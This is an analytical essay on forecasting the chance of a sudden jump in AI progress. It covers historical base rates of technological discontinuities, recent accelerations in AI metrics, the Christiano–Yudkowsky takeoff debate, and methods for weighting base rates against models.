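Nobody has counted how often a fast rival was approaching a threshold in trends that never jumped, so we don't know how strong this sign is as evidence. The sign preceded two of the survey's ten jumps. If it also appeared in 5% of the trends that never jumped, its Bayes factor is 4, almost exactly what Sempere's adjustment requires. But the 95% interval for two cases in ten runs from 6% to 52%, so even if the 5% were exact, the factor could be anything from about 1.2 to 10.

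### Recent breaks in AI trends

AI progress has sped up on several measures since 2024, and the survey's method can measure how far ahead of trend it is on each. The most striking break is in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word after seeing the first three. The loss on a test text is the average over all its words or word fragments.

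*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's record of this measure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on held-out code from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

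Ten months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.13, which would have taken 5.9 years at the old rate. Subtracting the ten months leaves the trend about five years ahead, half the ten years the survey requires for a moderate jump. The fall was also spread over several models, so each step was smaller than five years. If the new rate continued, the total lead would reach ten years in the autumn of 2027.

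The five-year figure is also due in large part to slow progress beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the old rate was unusually low. The lead after ten months would be only about two years if the underlying rate were twice as high. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments partway through the series, and notes that the test text is small.

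Loss measures prediction and leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but a large gap in capability scores, 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3.

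Broader measures sped up earlier and by less. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to early data on four measures and checked each curve against later data. Three measures had accelerated, and were best described by a one-off jump when reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as fast. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have focused their training. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

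That one-off jump is small by the survey's standard. On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 6 points higher than o1-mini had three months earlier, so it was about nine months ahead of that trend.

| Measure | New pace as a multiple of the old | Years gained on the old trend per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss at OpenAI, since February 2026 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
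| Epoch AI's index, since September 2024 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Time horizon, recent models | 2 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks | 2 (1.1 to 2.9) | 1.0 (0.1 to 1.9) |

These figures depend on where the analyst puts the break. In another fit by Epoch AI, the index speeds up by 90% in April 2024, and the time horizon by only 40% that October. The measures also do not move together, since loss broke from its trend when two capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

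To update on AI's recent speed-up, a forecaster would need to know how often past trends sped up first and jumped later, and the survey's published counts do not give that number. They do show that at least 70% of the trends with a jump had a sharp change in growth, compared with at most one in 18 of the others. This gives a Bayes factor of about 13, enough to raise 8% to over 50%. But that factor does not fit AI's case, because in 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change, at least one such change coincided with a jump, while AI's recent trends have sped up without a ten-year jump.

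### A slow trend that AI has entered

Mathematics comes closer to a jump. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Treated as one step, these results are at least 33 years ahead of the earlier trend, well over the threshold for a moderate jump. However, they did not arrive in one step, so whether they qualify depends on how finely one divides the six months.

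The pattern resembles the one for transatlantic flight. In mid-2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but contributed little to solving famous open problems. They were improving much faster than mathematicians, and the record of solved problems changed abruptly once they were good enough to add to it. Someone watching only the rate at which people solved such problems would have had no warning.

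The number of problems solved depends on effort as well as ability. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 results in October, which came from about 4,000 problems it gave its model. The model produced results for about 9% of the problems, and some of those results covered only special cases. Each result took computing worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, a company can try thousands of problems where mathematicians would have had to choose a few, so the total rises even if the success rate is modest. Publishing hundreds of results on one day also makes the record look more abrupt than the underlying work was.

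The choice of metric is a bigger problem. djbinder made the count after the wave of results had become famous. Suppose a forecaster could have picked any of 20 fields, and each had a 5% chance of showing a lead this large for reasons unrelated to a coming jump. If the fields are independent, the chance that at least one would show it is 64%. Finding one such field then has a Bayes factor of at most 1.6, compared with up to 20 for a lead in a field named in advance.

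Other fields look less dramatic. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which METR published in August, plotted every source of data its researchers could find. Public discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, mathematical results somewhat, and improvements on optimisation problems not dramatically. The best protection against selective evidence is to choose beforehand which signs to watch. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd watches several, including benchmark results, AI companies' revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. That price should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips.

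AI Impacts had named one relevant sign in advance. In discussing AlphaZero, a program that plays several games, it wrote that it would expect more jumps around human-level AI if recent progress included at least one substantial jump on a metric that people had already worked hard to improve. Such a case would add to the count, and it would also suggest that the popular expectation of jumps in AI was well founded. Mathematicians have worked hard on famous open problems, so the 2026 results meet the condition if six months of results count as a substantial jump.

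### Combining the evidence

A forecaster can multiply Bayes factors only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both if a jump is coming and if it is not. A forecaster who starts from 8% might use factors of 1.5 for the chance that intelligence is simple, 2 for an approaching threshold and 1.6 for the results in mathematics. The threshold factor is 2 rather than the earlier 4 because the 4 was based on a guess of 5%. The combined factor is 4.8, which raises the probability to 29%, close to Sempere's 30%.

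But the results in mathematics are the clearest example of AI crossing a threshold, so including both the results and the threshold largely counts the same evidence twice. Using only the threshold leaves a factor of 3 and a probability of 21%. A forecaster who sees no reason to think intelligence is unusually simple is left with a factor of 2 and a probability of 15%.

The 15% to 21% range is more plausible for slow trends that predate AI's involvement, such as the solving of old mathematical problems, than for fast AI metrics such as effective compute. On those fast metrics, the prior chance of a large jump is close to zero, so tripling it makes no practical difference.

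## Deciding how much weight the number deserves in takeoff forecasts

A forecaster who counts past jumps and then updates on evidence about AI might estimate a probability of 3% or 15%. Others start from a theory of how intelligence works and reach much higher figures. Researchers disagree about how much weight a count of past cases such as ships, bridges and bombs should have against such a theory, and some would give the count none.

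### What a low rate rules out

A low rate of jumps is most useful against arguments that would predict jumps everywhere. For example, someone might argue that a single clever idea can always transform a field, and conclude that AI has an even chance of a big jump. By the same reasoning, each of the 50 technologies on Sempere's list had an even chance, so about 25 should have jumped. Sempere found only 12, and at even odds the chance of 12 or fewer would be about 1 in 6,500. The argument fails as a general account of technology, but an argument that applies only to AI could still hold.

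Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, raised a similar problem in 2021. Startups often have plausible arguments that they are about to revolutionise an industry. Karnofsky did not see how he could put the probability of a jump in AI above 5% without also putting it above 5% for a great many of these companies. The investor Peter Thiel had backed many startups with grand plans for physical products, and Karnofsky thought none had come close to achieving those plans.

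### The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Karnofsky was commenting on a long debate between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano argued that many people will work on anything obviously valuable, and that progress is mostly gradual in fields with a lot of spending. AI could still be an exception, as nuclear weapons were, but Christiano thought there were excellent arguments for treating nuclear weapons differently and had heard none as good for AI.

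In a 2021 discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra said the AI Impacts survey is used in this argument to estimate how often someone finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology when people are already putting a lot of resources into improving it. For that comparison, bridges and AI need to have only that effort in common. Cotra also stressed that nobody was using the survey to predict how much mature AI would eventually change the world, which Christiano agreed would be a great deal.

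Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, expected AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI systems were improving AI. He considered a sudden algorithmic leap at the same moment a "separate, additional miracle", so a forecast that includes both should get a much lower probability.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach and did not think bridge lengths or atomic weapons had anything to do with the question. He compared Christiano and Shulman to observers at the dawn of humanity who measure how high various species fly and calculate how surprising it would be for one to leave the atmosphere. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew when earlier machines had not, and people at the time could not have predicted this by studying trends in travel.

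Cotra replied that the first flight was not a jump in anything that many people were trying to improve. Many people wanted cheaper travel, but the first aeroplane did not lower the cost per mile, and few people were competing to fly higher. Christiano thought AI had already had its equivalent of the first flight and was now in the long period of improvement that follows.

Two analogies from later in the debate show where the disagreement lies. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, imagined hearing that a stranger named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Most people don't have one, so the claim deserves a probability below 10%, even though other people's homes have no effect on Alice's. Learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween would raise that probability a lot. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined a customer walking into a bookshop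 and worrying that it might not have a certain book because most shops sell no books. Once the customer knows that it is a bookshop, the rate for all shops is irrelevant.

Both analogies are sound, but they lead to different conclusions because they assume different amounts of knowledge. Bensinger thought AI was more like the bookshop because humans had already shown what general intelligence can do. Shah saw no detail about AI comparable to the haunted house, but would have changed the estimate if general intelligence required something as new as nuclear physics was. They therefore disagree mostly about how much anyone knows about the route to human-level AI, and a larger survey of past technologies would not settle that.

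Richard Ngo, who also took part, suggested that history could still help by showing how rare great leaps of insight are and how often people exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies. Bensinger answered that in 1800, even a little uncertain reasoning about physics would have been much more useful than either fact for estimating the power of a nuclear bomb.

A reader of the debate suggested that some first versions are much better than others because their builders already had a theory to work from. Physicists had the theory of nuclear weapons before anyone built one, and their calculations let the Manhattan Project produce a working device on its first try. Thomas Savery's steam engine of 1698 preceded Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines by 126 years, and the early engines were extremely inefficient. AI developers still rely heavily on experiment, so if this explanation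 is right, a weak first version is more likely.

### New ideas and incremental improvement

Another reader objected that Christiano's argument treats all progress as one kind. The reader argued that incremental improvement is fairly predictable but qualitatively new ideas are not, citing semiconductors, which did not evolve gradually out of an earlier technology. The reader did not expect most new ideas to cause jumps, because the first working version is often only slightly better than what it replaces. The reader expected them to change the growth rate instead, so extrapolating from the earlier trend would fail.

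The reader also thought that AI might give less warning than other fields. Software tends to go quickly from an idea to a working version. Much of the remaining work on a commercial product goes into its interface and its connections to other software, and a dangerous AI system might need neither.

Christiano replied that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. In a large field, people notice the new method and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, as they did with digital computers and deep learning. A forecaster can then draw a fairly smooth curve for each method and estimate where the two will cross.

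This argument gives more reason to doubt that a jump would be a surprise than to doubt that one would happen. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped even though aeroplanes and ocean liners had both improved fairly smoothly. Someone tracking both trends would have expected that jump, but someone using only the rate of past jumps would have given it a low probability.

The two sides found it hard to test their views against each other. Cotra proposed choosing a set of AI performance measures and betting on how many would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky was interested but pessimistic, partly because it was unclear what would count as a break. Each side also thought its own view fitted ordinary experience, so both would consult the same trends and make similar short-term predictions. The bet would have ended around 2024, when several AI trends began to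 speed up.

Investment in AI is weak evidence about how sudden takeoff will be. One AI safety researcher later treated the enormous spending on AI as favoring a gradual takeoff by a factor of about two, because gradualists had predicted it and it didn't follow from the theory of a sudden takeoff. An update of that size would lower a 90% probability of a sudden takeoff only to about 82%.

### Whether 5% is too low

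Shah used 5% as a starting probability for AI, assuming that about one technology in 20 makes the relevant kind of jump. Sempere objected that the rate was much higher among the 50 technologies from Wikipedia, 24% of which had big jumps.

Shah thought 24% was reasonable for a jump at some point in a field's history, but the debate was about a jump near human-level AI. The 24% is consistent with about 5% for that narrower case if about a fifth of the chance falls near human-level AI. Shah had other reasons to go lower. Many people had worked on AI for 60 years and had probably found most of the easy improvements, nothing known about AI seemed likely to cause a jump, and the jump under discussion was much larger than most on Sempere's list. Together, these reasons would have put Shah's estimate well below 5% if Shah had not allowed for the possibility of being wrong.

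Shah also went through Sempere's twelve big jumps, but admitted knowing little about most of them. Aviation and the polymerase chain reaction were new abilities that few people had been trying to improve. Radar progressed through a huge wartime effort, which a gradualist would expect to produce fast results. Shah accepted nuclear weapons and printing, and tentatively rockets and aluminium, as the kind of jump that matters for AI. That is four in 50, or 8%, the same as Sempere's own estimate for large, robust jumps, though the two lists of four may contain different technologies.

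Sempere's objection therefore shows that 5% is too low as a rate for a technology's whole history, but not that it is too low for the arrival of human-level AI. The probability in that case depends mainly on the size of the jump and on how much of the history counts.

### Analogy and borrowed authority

Yudkowsky has proposed a strict test for reference classes. If the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. Reference class forecasting has a good record on questions such as how late someone will buy Christmas presents this year, based on previous years. Choosing five historical events that all had the same outcome and adding AI as the sixth is a different method, so that record does not justify trusting it as much.

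The ten events that caused large, robust jumps fit this description because they are all jumps. The survey as a whole fits it less well, because 26 of its 38 trends had no large, robust jump and two of the 38 are about AI. A pyramid and a superconductor are also so different that AI may differ from either no more than they differ from each other. But a class that passes Yudkowsky's test by being so varied is not very informative. In the hierarchical model, the rate for an unfamiliar kind of metric could be anything from 3% to 88%.

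One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that the difference is a matter of degree. Even predicting this year's lateness from the last ten years requires judging that this year is similar, though that is much easier than making any such judgement about AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was more concerned about how people use the term "outside view". It originally meant estimating a probability from frequencies in a reference class of similar events. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists other things that people had begun to call by the same name, including deference to experts, adjustments for bias, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. Kokotajlo's impression was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. In the rest, people were relying on the good reputation of that method while doing something else. Kokotajlo recommended that they drop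 the term and describe what they are doing.

A critical review published with the post defended the term "outside view". The reviewer argued that "truth" and "entropy" still describe something real even though people misuse them too. The reviewer had found the distinction between outside and inside views very helpful, and would only ask people to be more specific when it matters. Kokotajlo called this moderate version sensible but stood by his original ban, arguing that the disagreement depended on whether the ban helped or harmed actual conversations. Another reader kept the terms but used them to distinguish arguments from patterns from arguments from mechanisms, without assuming that either is better.

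Wording an estimate of a jump more specifically takes little extra effort. A reader can check the claim that "none of six performance measures had a large jump, which gives 12.5% under Laplace's rule." The statement "on the outside view, a jump is unlikely" might refer to the same calculation or to none. Kokotajlo accepts that reference classes are sometimes the right tool.

### Jumps that the chosen metric would miss

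Kokotajlo has also argued that jumps are more likely than a study of one metric suggests. A model could be on trend at predicting text but far ahead of trend at reasoning or writing code, and a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. If there were ten such abilities, each with an independent 3% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump would be 26%.

The true figure is probably lower, because the same models and training methods improve many abilities together. The list must also include only abilities that matter. An AI Impacts researcher thought that a jump in AI's ability to diagnose cancer would not be concerning, but that a jump in its ability to predict geopolitics would be more worrying. With those two qualifications, Kokotajlo is right, and a forecaster who cares about a jump in any of several abilities should not use the rate for a single ability.

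The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that the distinction between jumps and smooth progress is useful, because someone with enough archival research and hindsight can nearly always find a variable that changed smoothly. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, for example, but the pandemic still caught governments unprepared. Branwen would ask whether a change was abrupt for other large groups and their ability to make decisions. The growth of European ships was abrupt for the Aztecs, even though it may have been gradual for shipbuilders.

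Sempere answered that the list of 50 technologies did not depend on finding a smooth variable. Radar improved through a series of versions during the Second World War, but Sempere counted it as a jump because progress was so fast. Radar also affected German decisions by making their submarines much less effective.

This answers the criticism of Sempere's method, but Branwen's larger point still holds. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month without departing from its trend. A survey of jumps would not count this growth, yet a government that reviews its plans every month would respond far too late. To estimate the chance of being caught unprepared, researchers would need different data, such as what governments and companies expected at the time and how long they took to respond. The rate of jumps can support a claim about warning signs in a metric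 only for people who watch that metric and can act on it quickly.

### Averaging the base rate with a model

A forecaster who gives some weight to both history and a model of AI can average their log odds. With 30% of the weight on history, the formula is

log odds of the result = 0.3 × log odds of the base rate + 0.7 × log odds from the model

The table shows the result for three base rates and three model forecasts.

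| Base rate | Model gives 30% | Model gives 50% | Model gives 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 22% | 34% | 48% |
| 32% | 31% | 44% | 59% |

With the model at 50%, moving the base rate from 1% to 32% raises the result from 20% to 44%. With the base rate at 10%, moving the model from 30% to 70% raises the result from 22% to 48%. The two disputes therefore matter about equally, even though the base rate has less than half the weight of the model. This is because moving from 1% to 32% multiplies the odds by about 47, while moving from 30% to 70% multiplies them by only 5.4.

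The base-rate dispute is easier to reduce, because much of it is about what to count. For the same jumps in the survey, the base rate ranges from 1% to 32%, depending on whether the forecaster counts years, records, progress or trends. Choosing the metric and the exposure removes much of that range without new data. A forecaster who chooses an AI performance measure might be left with a base rate between 3% and 15%, and a result between 26% and 37% if the model's estimate is 50%.

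Collecting more cases would now help less than improving the model. Sempere's estimate of four jumps in 50 technologies has a 95% interval from 3% to 19%, which leaves the result between 26% and 39%. If someone studied ten times as many technologies and found 40 jumps in 500, the result would lie between 30% and 35%. The 450 extra technologies would narrow the range by about nine percentage points. Finding out whether the model should give 30% or 70% would remove a range of 26 points, though that could be much harder.

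The 30% weight is only an illustration, and the choice of weight can matter more than either dispute. With a base rate of 10% and a model estimate of 50%, the result is 45% if the base rate has a tenth of the weight and 12% if it has nine-tenths. Kokotajlo criticises forecasters who mix outside and inside views in proportions chosen by intuition, and denies that forecasting tournaments support the practice. It would be better to collect many old technology forecasts, each with a base rate and a model, and find which weight would have predicted the outcomes best, but nobody appears to have done this for jumps.

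A forecaster can check the average by working out the update it implies. Moving from a base rate of 10% to 34% is the same as applying a Bayes factor of 4.7. That update is justified if the argument behind the model is 4.7 times as likely to look convincing if a jump is coming as if it is not. If the model already takes the historical rate into account, averaging its estimate with the base rate counts that rate twice.

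Averaging in log odds also gives very small probabilities great influence. A base rate of 0.01% would pull a model forecast of 50% down to 6%, whereas averaging the probabilities directly with the same weights would give 35%. This is a danger for fast AI metrics, where a jump worth a century of progress is nearly impossible. A model that gives 50% almost certainly describes a different event, such as a rapid series of small improvements, and the two numbers should not be averaged.

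### What recent takeoff models use

The most detailed recent takeoff models do not use a historical rate of jumps. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) reviews methods of forecasting human-level AI from expert opinion, intuition, AI revenue growth, comparisons with the brain's computing power, and benchmark trends. It relies mainly on benchmark trends, starting with METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. It then simulates how quickly AI would speed up its own development as it automates programming and then the choice of research directions.

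The model's probabilities come from estimates of these processes. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, it gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating all of a leading AI company's programming to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance that it does so within three years. Lifland then raised these to 30% and 60% by judgement, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. Raising 43% to 60% doubles the odds, so judgement still plays a large part in the final forecast.

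Takeoff forecasts do use history in a few places. For example, the AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. This closely matches the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, which gives a trend a 50% chance of breaking within a period equal to its current age. For a six-year-old trend, that version gives a 14% chance of a break in the next year.

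Kokotajlo, who also works on the model, raised the possibility of treating new paradigms in AI as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope. A historical rate would be a natural way to estimate that chance, but AI Impacts did not publish a yearly rate for sharp changes in growth.

A mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project also uses no jump rate. It adds two more trends, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn, to the forecast of when AI will automate programming. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. That agreement is weaker evidence about jumps, because all three methods extrapolate present trends and would miss the same sudden break. The developers also acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choice of inputs.

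The update lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs because developers must train a new model before they can benefit from many software improvements. These waits could slow progress but also make it more uneven. Suppose AI makes ten years' worth of progress at the old rate each year, but every improvement waits for a three-month training run. Each new model would be 2.25 years ahead of the old trend. To reach the survey's ten-year threshold in one step, progress would have to be 41 times as fast as before.

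Leaving out the historical rate is reasonable for a model of feedback, since the survey measures single steps, but less so if the developers believe that a new method could suddenly transform AI before the feedback becomes strong. One AI safety researcher has estimated a 10% chance of a jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI fully automates AI research. The survey can't be used to check that estimate directly, because its smallest jump is ten years. A count of two-year jumps in fast-moving technologies would be more useful to takeoff modellers than a longer list of 100-year jumps.

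### How recent AI forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in the past two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

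Todd's own forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress, although they assumed only that existing trends would continue. In March 2025, Todd expected the main drivers of progress, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, to keep working through 2028. They have so far, but Todd's figures for the end of 2026 were still too low.

At least one prominent exception is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, which predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they revised this to about 75% in July as more data arrived. People who expect extremely fast progress could therefore still be too optimistic.

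Superforecasters, who are known for using base rates, did worst. This may be because they used base rates, because they knew less about AI, or because they extrapolated from old data. Separating these explanations would require comparing similar forecasters who did and did not use base rates.

The forecasts were also about the speed of progress, and a forecast can be much too slow even if there is no jump. If AI advanced twice as fast as its old trend for 18 months, it would be only 18 months ahead of that trend. To be ten years ahead after the same period, it would have to advance nearly eight times as fast.

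Todd's comparison also contains less evidence than the number of questions suggests. If AI progress speeds up, forecasts of test scores, revenue and programming ability can all be too low for the same reason. The record is a good reason to expect faster progress than the usual estimates and to use wider ranges, but it provides very little information about whether the chance of a large jump is 3% or 30%.

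AI forecasters might allow better tests of whether historical rates improve forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Researchers could ask them for thousands of forecasts about technical metrics, with and without historical rates, and score the answers as results come in. Nobody yet knows how well their skill carries over to less traditional questions, and a takeoff is an extreme case because it will happen at most once.

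### Checking someone else's estimate

These questions expose most of the serious problems in an estimate of the chance of a jump:

- Which metric, what size of jump and what period does the forecaster mean? A probability without all three could refer to almost any of the figures that the survey supports.
- Is there room for a jump of that size on the chosen metric?
- Who chose the past cases, and did they already know which ones had jumped?
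- How much would the answer change if one more of the past cases had jumped?
- Do the reasons for adjusting the rate apply to AI in particular, or to most technologies, in which case the historical rate already includes them?
- How much weight does the historical rate get, and what would the forecast be with a tenth or nine-tenths of the weight on it?
- What could happen in the next two years that would make the forecaster change the number, and by how much?
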